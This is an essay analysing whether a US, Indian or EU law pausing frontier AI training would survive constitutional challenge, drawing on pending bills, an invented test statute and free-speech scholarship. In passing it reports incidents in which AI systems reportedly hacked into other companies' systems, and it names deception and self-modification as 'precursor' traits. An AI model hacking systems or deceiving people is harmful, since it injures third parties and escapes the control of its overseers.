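# Would a legal pause on frontier AI training survive constitutional challenge?

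## What a legal pause on AI training would be, and how courts would test it

A pause on AI training is a law that forbids training certain artificial intelligence models for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wrote that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. Neither happened, but by the autumn of 2026 members of the US Congress had written bills that would impose a moratorium. If one became law, a developer with billions of dollars at stake would probably sue. Whether the law survived would depend on exactly what it forbade and which test the judges applied.

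A legal pause on frontier AI training would forbid a computation called a training run. The run produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what the model does with any input. Chips start from more or less random weights, run a batch of data through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, adjust each weight to reduce the error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Engineers can count the additions and multiplications involved, at least roughly, so a legislature can set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which the law applies. One such threshold is 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in about eleven and a half days. The count is at best an indirect measure of danger, because a developer who learns to get more out of each operation can build a more capable model and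 stay under the threshold.

Legislators can slow the training of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability available at the time) in a few ways. An outright ban forbids training runs regardless of who proposes them or how careful the plan is. A licensing rule forbids a run until an authority approves it, so much depends on how the authority decides and how quickly. A halt to data-center construction doesn't restrict training itself, so a company with enough chips already running could continue. For a court, the important difference is how close each measure comes to restricting anything that might count as speech, and a construction halt is far from doing so.

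### The bills before Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Its central provision would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued with the announcement, defined superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also included any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That clause is narrower because it excludes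 a model that only equals people, but it is still loose enough to invite a vagueness challenge.

The bill's temporary pause would apply sooner, from the day of enactment. It would cover work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, companies could build or sell such systems only under a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would file plans before development and get final approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

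The bill contains a ban, a pause and a licensing rule, and a court could in principle uphold one part and strike down another. The pause looks the most vulnerable of the three in one respect, its lack of an end date. If the department never filled its posts, or a later administration chose not to fill them, the pause would continue.

Individuals who violate or circumvent the bans could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. In a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors likened the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. To justify the bill, they cited recent incidents in which, they said, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI systems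 hacked into other companies' systems. They also quoted the companies' past commitments to halt development if safeguards fell behind. Those commitments could matter in court, because a developer arguing that no reasonable legislature would order a pause would have to explain why it once promised to impose one on itself.

The other bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day of enactment. Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Congress as S. 4214 on 25 March. It covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The halt would lift only after Congress passed further laws that, among other conditions, provided for federal approval of AI products before release,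 protected workers from displacement, shielded households from higher electricity bills and gave affected communities a veto over construction. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The bill would also bar exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws.

A lenient court needs only one acceptable reason for a law, and S. 4214 offers half a dozen. A strict court would consider each reason separately and ask, for example, whether stopping every building site in the country is a sensible way to secure union wages. The bill's findings on danger consist mostly of quotations, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes humanity out. Such quotations are some evidence, but considerably weaker than the studies and test results a skeptical judge would want.

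Sanders's website has the full text of the superintelligence bill and a section-by-section summary, and the government's publishing office has posted the full text of S. 4214. Neither bill appears to have moved beyond its first steps. The superintelligence bill still had no number on the day its sponsors unveiled it, and *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) describes a Senate speech around the start of December in which Sanders was still urging colleagues to take up such legislation. Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, listed no action on S. 4214 after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in March (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June, and LegiScan's entry showed it waiting in committee over the summer (*Artificial Intelligence Data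 Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

They might gain allies. The Associated Press, in a story that Fortune ran as *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the superintelligence bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but Republicans lost control in the November midterms. Within days Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was pressing his party to pass a data-center moratorium while it still had a majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Leading House Democrats called for one the following week, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported. The momentum is behind stopping construction, the form of pause with the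 weakest link to speech and the least direct effect on training.

### The test statute

Real bills make poor specimens for comparing courts. They bundle several rules together, their wording changes between announcement and introduction, and a judge could dispose of one on some side issue without reaching the question of training at all. An invented law is cleaner. The test statute below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it in this form:

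1. Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations unless a new agency has licensed it.
2. A developer whose application the agency refuses may appeal to a court.
3. The law expires 24 months after it takes effect.

This section considers such a law passed by the US Congress, India's Parliament or the European Union's legislature. Its threshold resembles one already proposed in Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems, and Congress Docket gives its threshold as more than 10^26 operations. Senior Trump administration officials have also considered a form of licensing, in which frontier models would need approval much as drugs do, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. The commentary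 describes a June 2026 export-control order against one Anthropic model as a "de facto licensing regime".

The test statute is less restrictive than the Sanders-Casar pause in three ways. Its threshold is ten times higher, so it covers fewer training runs. It has a fixed end date. And a developer can get permission to train while it is in force, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would make everyone wait for the department. These differences are meant to favor the government, so if a court would strike down even this version, the harsher bills would probably fail too.

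### How a US court picks its test

American courts have three main tests for a law of this kind, and which one they apply often decides the case. A judge would first ask whether the law restricts speech, which the First Amendment protects, or only conduct. A law can regulate conduct that involves words without counting as a restriction on speech. For example, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring forces an employer to take down a "whites only" sign, but courts still treat the ban as a regulation of conduct.

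If training is mere conduct, the court applies rational-basis review, under which a law stands if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television regulation, the Supreme Court held that a legislature may act on rational speculation without evidence, and that the challenger must refute every reason that could conceivably support the law. Challengers seldom succeed. This standard would greatly help the government defend a pause, because much of the feared harm lies in the future.

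If training is speech, the court next asks whether the restriction depends on content, meaning the topic or the message. A restriction that ignores content gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves an important aim and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The classic case is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War. Congress had an important interest in a working draft system, and the law protected that system regardless of what a card-burner meant to express.

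A restriction that depends on content faces strict scrutiny. The government must prove that its aim is compelling and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it, and most laws fail this test. Under rational-basis review, by contrast, the developer must show that the danger could not justify the law.

If training is speech, the test statute's trigger looks neutral, because it counts operations the same way whether the model will write sonnets or predict the shapes of proteins. The license is the weak spot, because the agency needs grounds to refuse one. If it refused a license because a model might spread unwelcome political opinions, it would be judging content, and strict scrutiny would follow. If it refused because the model could break into a power grid, the developer would call that a judgment about the model's output, the government would call it a judgment about what a machine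 can do, and the level of scrutiny would depend on which argument the judge accepted.

If training is speech, then requiring a developer to get a license first is also a prior restraint, a rule that stops expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American judges distrust prior restraints more than almost any other kind of law. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, they have required prompt court review of a censor's refusal. The test statute's second clause partly meets that requirement by allowing an appeal, but it sets no deadline for the judges or the agency. Because the law lasts only 24 months, a slow appeal would do a developer little good.

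### The four steps in India and the European Union

Indian and European courts reach for a single tool, proportionality, whether the developer complains about its speech or its business. The Indian Supreme Court set the test out in four steps in *Modern Dental College* (2016), a dispute over private medical schools. In the EU the requirement comes from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 52 allows limits on rights only where they are necessary and serve a genuine public interest. A court asks whether:

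1. the law pursues a legitimate aim;
2. its means are suitable, so that they do something to advance that aim;
3. any milder measure would work as well;
4. the law strikes a fair balance between what it gains and what it costs the people it restricts.

The test statute easily passes the first step, since everyone would accept that preventing catastrophic accidents is a legitimate aim. Suitability is harder to show. A developer would argue that the law would not prevent such accidents, because dangerous models can come from training runs below 10^26 operations or from laboratories in other countries. The usual answer is that, at this stage, a measure only has to reduce the risk, not eliminate it.

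Most of the dispute would be over whether a milder measure would suffice, and the developer could point to measures already enacted or proposed. Bullock notes that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. He also describes a discussion draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, that would add federal rules and independent audits. A developer could argue that a legislature does not need to forbid training when it could inspect it. The government would have to reply that disclosure does not work as well. Bullock offers some support for that reply: he says Elon Musk's xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. Strict scrutiny in the US leads to much the same argument, so audits and reporting laws can weaken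 the case for a pause in any of these courts.

A court would then weigh the delay to the developer, its sunk investment and any delay in medicines or discoveries reaching the public against the reduction in a risk whose size nobody can state with confidence. The 24-month limit and the possibility of a license help the government more at this step than at any other.

Whether training counts as speech matters much less in India and Europe than in the United States, because Indian and European courts would apply the same four steps either way. They don't begin by assigning the case to one of three standards of review that largely determines the outcome. The classification still has some effect. India's constitution permits limits on speech only for listed reasons, such as the security of the state and public order, but permits limits on trade in the general public interest. European judges tend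 to give legislatures wide discretion over complex technical choices about business.

### Three positions on the outcome

No court appears to have ruled on a statutory pause on AI training, because no legislature seems to have enacted one. States and towns have paused data-center projects, and Giella reports that voters in the midterms approved 46 of 47 measures restricting them, but those measures concern land, power and water. Lawyers therefore argue from older cases on other subjects, and they hold roughly three views. The first is that a pause is unconstitutional censorship, because training a model is a way of creating and conveying information and the state may not require a license for that. The second is that a pause is valid safety regulation, because a training run is an industrial process and legislatures have always been free to stop dangerous ones. The third is that a pause can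 be constitutional even if training is speech, provided that its trigger does not depend on content and the law rests on a record of real danger, allows quick access to a judge and sets an end date.

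## The case that a pause would be struck down as a restriction on speech

The argument that a pause is censorship starts with the people who read what AI models write. Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, deliberately puts these readers first in *AI + 1A*. When critics ask why a chatbot should have free-speech rights, he answers that it doesn't need any, because its readers already have them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, works from the same premise. FIRE states in *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment* that people have rights, technologies do not, and people use this technology to communicate. After readers, Barthold turns to the developers and the editorial choices they make.

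Most of this writing is about the text and images a finished model produces, but a pause stops training before there is any output. To strike down the test statute on these grounds, a judge would have to extend speech protection from a model's output to the computation used to train it, and the precedents vary widely in how much they support that extension.

### The reader's right to information

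In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Court ruled that the law burdened the First Amendment rights of Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, so it did not need to decide what rights a publisher in Beijing might have. Barthold infers that a reader's right does not depend on who or what produced the text.

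Extending *Lamont*'s right to receive speech to a model's output is a small step, but extending it to training is a large one, because Lamont's magazine was already in the mail and nobody can read the answers of a model that hasn't been trained. Barthold anticipates part of this objection, that readers have a right only to whatever is left after the state has regulated AI at the source. He replies with *Smith v. California* (1959), which struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for any obscene book in the shop, even one they had never opened. The Court reasoned that a nervous bookseller would stock less, leaving the public with less to read. A developer who may not train will likewise have less to offer.

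Smith's customers, though, stood to lose books that authors had already written. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) also weighs against relying on readers' rights. The justices accepted that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, but still let the government keep him out of the country. Barthold calls that case "a wash" and leaves it off his list. A developer fighting a pause would be asking for more than Mandel's hosts did, and the public could keep using every model that already existed while the test statute was in force. The reader's right is a good answer to the claim that text without a human author falls outside the Constitution, but a developer needs rights of its own to challenge a law on training.

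### Editorial choice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social-media companies could remove, demote or label their users' posts. The companies' trade groups sued, and the Supreme Court took up the challenges in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a business engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's speech into a product of its own. She concluded that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube.

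Barthold thinks developers do much the same. They choose the text that a model trains on, and the model tends to reproduce the spread of opinion in that text. They set the objectives and reward signals, and add guardrails so that the model refuses, for example, to help build a weapon. When Google's Gemini drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, he points out, people were angry at Google because they understood that the company controlled what the system produced.

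Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but questioned in a separate opinion whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI system. Barthold considers this the wrong question, because one human choice at some earlier point in the process is enough as long as the end product is expressive. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. The organizers of a Boston St. Patrick's Day parade let almost anyone march, and the Court still protected them in *Hurley* (1995).

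Even if he is right about that, *Moody* applies only loosely to training. The passage on feeds was guidance to the lower courts. The ruling itself vacated both judgments because neither appeals court had weighed the laws' unconstitutional applications against their legitimate ones. The Supreme Court also protected curators from being ordered to carry messages they would rather exclude. The test statute contains no such order, since it restricts only the size of the run and leaves data and guardrails to the developer.

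The best reply, made in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), is that the size of a work is also an editorial choice. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia Law School, compares limiting the size of a language model to regulating the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music, and concludes that strict scrutiny must follow. The comparison helps show that training is speech, but it doesn't settle how strict the test should be. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court let New York City control the volume at Central Park concerts, and it applied intermediate scrutiny because the rule did not depend on what the bands played. A cap on training operations looks more like that volume limit than like a rule about what bands may play.

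### The model as information

Paradis's second argument concerns the weights themselves. He says an AI system combines algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, with weights, which are data. Courts give instructions fairly weak protection, and the older rulings on computer code are about programs. But a language model's weights encode a huge body of human writing, so he counts them as "pure speech".

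Other scholars object that no human writes the weights and no human can read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and that instrumental music has full protection without stating any idea. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, so the weights carry a point of view. The disc comparison is weaker because a disc plays back a recording that somebody made, while weights can generate any number of contradictory texts. Paradis admits this difference but says he can't find a reason in existing doctrine why it should matter.

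A developer challenging a pause would quote the Supreme Court's statement in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". In that case the Court struck down, six to three, a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, and barred drug companies from using the records for marketing without the doctor's consent.

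Read alone, the sentence fits training well, because a training run creates new information. But the Court struck down Vermont's law because it let academic researchers buy the records and shut out marketers, which singled out one message and one group of speakers. The majority wrote that the result would have been the same if the records were a mere commodity. It declined to decide whether some kinds of information might fall outside the rule that information is speech, and it repeated that laws aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. *Sorrell* would therefore be strong authority against an agency that licensed research models and refused political ones, but only that one sentence would help challenge a limit based solely on the number of training operations.

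Another difficulty with treating weights as speech is that the test statute covers more than language models. Paradis limits his claim to language models and assumes that a model for playing Go or predicting how proteins fold gets only the protection of scientific data. Under *Moody*, a developer who wants the whole law struck down must show that a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to the legitimate ones. They could probably show this if nearly every run above the threshold produces a model that writes, but it would be harder if many produce models for biology or robotics.

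### Writing values into a model

One argument that deals with training directly came out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Özden argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that the company could have relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a Colorado designer, wanted to make wedding websites but feared that the state's anti-discrimination law would force her to make them for same-sex couples. The Court held that Colorado could not compel her to create expressive work carrying a message she rejected.

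Özden, then a third-year law student at Cornell, sees Anthropic in Smith's position. The company's staff write a "constitution" of about 30,000 words setting out the values they want the model Claude to have, then train Claude on it. Researchers also use judgment during training, deciding how many times the model should revise its answers, whether it refuses too much, and when to stop before it gets preachy. Özden therefore considers training to be expression, even if a court never decides whose speech the output is. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) answer Barrett by arguing that the human choice is easy to find, because identifiable people write these documents and a company publishes them under its own name.

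*303 Creative* gives this argument limited support. Colorado had agreed with Smith that her websites would be expressive, so the justices did not have to decide what makes a product expressive, which would be the central question in a case about training. Smith also objected to being made to create something, whereas a pause would stop developers from creating something. Özden concedes much of this. The post describes federal proposals for compute thresholds as content-neutral and expects them to face only rational-basis review, or intermediate scrutiny if a company could comply with a neutral rule only by retraining its model's values.

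Licensing could change that if the agency refused a license until the developer removed a value from its constitution or added another. The developer would then be in Smith's position, with an official dictating its message, and Özden's argument would apply in full.

### Ink, paper and compute

The precedent that best fits a compute threshold is *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974. The Court objected that the tax singled out the press and, within the press, fell on a handful of the largest papers. The justices found no sign of a motive to censor beyond the structure of the tax, although Barthold writes that Minnesota was plainly out to suppress expression. The case is therefore more useful to developers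 than he suggests, because they would not have to prove that Congress wanted to silence anyone.

On this analogy, computing power is the ink, the threshold of 10^26 operations is the exemption, and a few very large companies are the newspapers that pay. FIRE's *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024) comes close to this view, arguing that the country should treat the tools of knowledge production as "legally inseparable from the knowledge itself", just as it treats the printing press. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article prompted by the 2023 pause letter, sets out how the argument would apply to a cap on training. People use generative AI largely to produce prose, images and music, so one of the main effects of a cap would be less expression, and a court should not dismiss that as incidental.

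Barthold uses *Minneapolis Star* to attack a proposal to exclude AI from the free-speech clause of Minnesota's constitution, so applying the case to training requires further argument. The press has to obey general economic laws, but Minnesota lost because it had created a special burden for publishers when an ordinary sales tax would have raised the money. A law on training runs is also a special burden, which helps the developer. But newspapers use ink only to print, whereas a large training run yields a model that may also write software or operate machines. The Court left room for special treatment justified by some special characteristic of the press, and the government would argue by analogy that the ability to cause a catastrophe justifies special treatment of training.

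### A license to train as a license to publish

If choosing data is editing, weights are information and computing power is ink, then an agency that licenses training is licensing publication, which is a prior restraint. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court sided with R. J. Thomas, a union leader who had addressed oil workers in Texas without the permit that state law required of organizers, and noted that the permit rule also infringed the workers' right to hear him. Coleman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, written testimony for FIRE to Kentucky legislators, argues that people who design AI systems for expressive purposes have the same protection as people who use them.

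The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reaches a similar conclusion. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish the slogan "code is speech". Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, apply the slogan to the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's most capable models. They argue that restricting access to a model raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did, but accept that the real cybersecurity risks may in the end justify limited rules.

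Those export controls blocked access to models that already existed, and Thomas needed his permit to speak to a crowd. A developer can train a model without ever releasing it, so the government can argue that it is licensing an industrial process and that nobody will inspect the opinions in the finished model's output. The advocates' strongest answer is that preventing a work from being created suppresses more speech than blocking its publication.

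The Sanders-Casar bill would be easier to attack on these grounds than the test statute. Its ban on systems with "precursor" traits, which include the capacity to automate AI research, also covers possessing and funding them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A ban on possession invites comparison with *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. Barthold concedes that *Stanley* rests partly on the privacy of the home, which would give little protection to a company with a data center.

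### Models that act

A program that breaks into a company's server, as in the incidents behind the Sanders-Casar bill, does not inform anyone, and it is hard to see whose speech a ban on such programs would restrict.

Advocates of the speech argument mostly agree, and reply that the state should forbid the break-in. Barthold accepts laws against using a model to discriminate in hiring, and he accepts regulation of a developer's cybersecurity. He objects when officials use the label "conduct" to justify controlling what information goes into a model or comes out. FIRE leaves uses such as self-driving cars out of its argument. McMullan and Frazier think that rules about what agents do, such as a duty to carry out a contract in good faith, are the most likely to survive a challenge.

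Özden shows the difference with an imaginary company, Murderbot Inc., whose robot bodyguards kill innocent people by mistake. A ban on training civilian AI to kill would regulate the values in a model and would face strict scrutiny. If the law instead prohibited civilian robots from killing, it would regulate robots, and the company could comply by adding a software filter or a physical lock without changing the model.

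Barthold goes further, arguing that people would have a right to read what AI agents post even if no developer's editorial right applies. The bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may be so far removed from any human that no such editorial right exists. The right to read would cover the agents' posts, but not actions such as transferring money or shutting down a pump.

Policing only the act assumes that somebody can stop it in time. Murderbot Inc. can fit a lock, but supporters of a pause doubt that anyone can build a reliable one for a much more capable system, and they want the law to apply before such a system exists. Barthold dismisses AI that sets out to harm people as too speculative to plan for, much like worrying that a supervillain might secretly take over every newspaper. He wrote that in March 2026, six months before the bill's sponsors cited companies' own admissions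 about hacking. A developer who argues that the state should punish break-ins and leave training alone is arguing that a milder rule would work, so a judge would want evidence of how well anyone can control a finished model.

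## The case that a pause would be upheld as ordinary safety regulation

Under rational-basis review, a government defending a pause would not have to prove how dangerous or controllable a finished model is. For that standard to apply, it must persuade the court that the pause doesn't restrict speech. It could argue that a model's output is nobody's protected speech, so preventing a model from being built restricts no one's speech. Or it could argue that a training run is an industrial process rather than speech, whatever the model later writes.

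### Nobody's speech

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib, a University of Houston law professor who also advises the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, considers whose speech a model's output might be. He starts with developers. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that video games are protected because they communicate their makers' ideas. Salib's example is *Papers, Please*, in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state and the designer clearly has a view of such states. The developer of a language model, by contrast, aims for a system that can produce text on any subject, from any point of view. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but probably no one at OpenAI wanted to say anything about them.

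Salib answers Özden's point that companies train their values into models by comparing a company to a mother who teaches her daughter to be kind. When the daughter says she loves Aunt Jennifer, she isn't speaking for her mother, who may dislike Jennifer. The analogy works well for a model's outputs, but Özden claimed that training itself is expression, and Salib leaves that partly open. A person who rates a model's answers during training may be expressing an opinion, or may be more like a factory worker rejecting a faulty brake shoe. Salib prefers the second view but doesn't defend it.

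He also rejects the claim that the output is the user's speech. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo and got one that mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe leaves out. He argues that this mistake isn't the user's, and that the poem becomes the user's speech only if the user adopts it, for example by posting it online.

The model has no rights of its own either. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, and in 1983 a federal appeals court said that a talking cat named Blackie had none. OpenAI's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up, so if none of them can claim the rootworm answer as their own speech, OpenAI can't either.

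Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reach a similar result by arguing that speech requires a speaker who intends to communicate. A black armband worn to protest a war is speech, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not. They point out that Google tells users Gemini's suggestions don't represent Google's views. They also compare models to parrots and say that intention requires sentience. Salib thinks the parrot comparison is wrong, because models generalize beyond their training data, and his argument doesn't depend on that comparison. A government lawyer would be wise to follow Salib and avoid a trial about machine consciousness.

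Both arguments are weaker when users steer a model closely. Mark (2025) argues in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that a person who speaks through a tool is still speaking, even if the tool is unpredictable. The source is a mentored research paper that its publisher calls a starting point.

### What readers keep

Atkinson and colleagues conclude that if there is no speech, users have little or no right to receive it. Salib concedes that readers do have an interest in what models write, but argues that it is weak when the "speaker" has no rights. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, which concerned a Belgian Marxist who was refused entry to the United States.

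The legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards *Mandel* as a special rule for immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court gave strong protection to Harry Bridges, a foreign-born union leader whom the government wanted to deport. Bridges had speech rights of his own because he lived in the United States. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview face to face.

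These cases support Salib's argument less than he suggests. Judges defer to the government at the border and in prisons for reasons unrelated to speech, and the government has always had more power to refuse entry than to deport residents. *Lamont*, the *Peking Review* case, is also a problem for him. Salib explains it as a privacy case, because the law made people identify themselves as readers of communist propaganda. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, read it as protecting American readers whatever rights the sender has. They add that a ban on Aristotle would plainly violate the First Amendment, even though the dead have no constitutional rights. Their reading of the Court's opinion is the more natural one.

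Volokh and colleagues are less sure about protection for developers. If every choice that influences a company's speech were protected, they note, hiring and firing would be protected too. That doubt helps the government, because the decision to start a training run is also a business choice, made well before anyone reads the model's output.

### From outputs to weights

A pause would stop a company from making weights, so the government also needs an argument about weights. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) offers one in defense of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous capabilities or else take precautions against their use. The three law professors, who disagree about whether the bill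 was good policy, start from the objection that Paradis tried to answer, that humans neither write nor read weights. Leading experts needed months just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. A law that restricts weights therefore restricts what the weights do.

They accept that a developer who can't prevent a model from designing a bioweapon might have to shelve it until safety research improves. They compare this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison fits the test statute better than the open-ended Sanders-Casar pause.

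Salib and colleagues also say courts should strike down a safety law if regulators reject every certification without reading it or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. An agency running the test statute would therefore have to read applications and be willing to grant some.

The developer could cite Salib's article against a pause. He wants to regulate outputs because nobody can tell from training data or weights whether a model will be dangerous. He writes that effective rules must let developers train and test a model, then impose legal consequences that depend on the results. This approach is milder than a pause, and it comes from a scholar on the government's side. The government would have to reply that a model can do harm before release, during testing or in-house use.

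### The bookstore in Kenmore

The industrial argument does not depend on who owns a model's words. Its main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). In 1982 an undercover deputy sheriff at an adult bookstore in Kenmore, New York, saw customers engaging in sex acts in view of the proprietor, and men solicited him at least four times. The district attorney sued to close the building for a year under a public-health law against places used for prostitution. New York's highest court refused to allow the closure because an order against the sexual activity would have solved the problem without stopping the sale of books.

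The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the sexual activity expressed nothing and that the health law had nothing to do with books, so the First Amendment did not apply. He reasoned that almost any penalty burdens somebody's speech. A thief in prison can't make speeches in the park, but this doesn't give him a First Amendment defense.

Under Burger's two exceptions, courts still apply First Amendment scrutiny if the punished conduct was itself expressive, as when O'Brien burned his draft card, or if a law on nonexpressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's ink tax did. Multiplying numbers on a chip conveys nothing to anyone, so the developer has a better chance with the second exception.

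Campbell (2016), in *Speech-Facilitating Conduct*, argues that since *Arcara* the Court has mostly asked whether a rule targets speech, and has paid much less attention to how heavily a general rule incidentally burdens it. The test statute is hard to classify on that basis. A cap on electricity for all heavy industry would plainly be general, but a rule for AI training alone falls on an industry best known for products that generate text. The rule would be easier to call general if more models for robotics or biology were above the threshold.

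Burger also noted that the bookstore's owners could sell the same books at another address. A developer under a pause could train only smaller models, wherever in the country it moved. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought the option to move didn't justify even the bookstore's closure, since a city couldn't ban public debate by telling residents to hold it elsewhere. He called the ruling a loophole for suppressing speech. Under the majority's ruling, owners might still have a claim if they could show that officials had used the health law as a pretext for suppressing books.

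### Regulating business since the 1930s

Without a speech claim, the developer mainly has a complaint about lost business, and American courts have rarely accepted such complaints since the late 1930s. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours for violating the freedom to make contracts. It abandoned that approach in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington State. The next year, in *United States v. Carolene Products*, it upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat, and said it would presume that facts existed to support such a law. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), it upheld an Oklahoma law that kept opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices conceded that the rule might often be wasteful but left that judgment to the legislature.

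Congress would have a much stronger justification for a pause than Oklahoma had for its rule on lenses. Salib cites a survey of AI researchers who put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. A skeptical judge could find many faults in that estimate but could not demand a better one under rational-basis review. Mark likewise concludes that equal protection and substantive due process, the doctrine behind *Lochner*, pose minimal obstacles to licensing models.

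In *LLMs and SCOTUS*, a post on his blog Bet On It, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan argues that the government can do almost anything to the industry if judges see it as an "artificial intelligence industry", but that almost all regulation is illegal if they see large language models, whose main product is words. Caplan hopes for the second outcome but would bet on the Court siding with the government. He overstates how much protection the second view would give, because laws restricting speech can survive intermediate scrutiny and sometimes strict scrutiny.

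### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

The federal government routinely licenses dangerous products. American drug companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it since 1938, after the liquid medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Since 1962, they have also had to submit evidence that it works. An airliner's wings must withstand one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service before the government will certify the design. Nobody may build a commercial nuclear reactor without federal approval.

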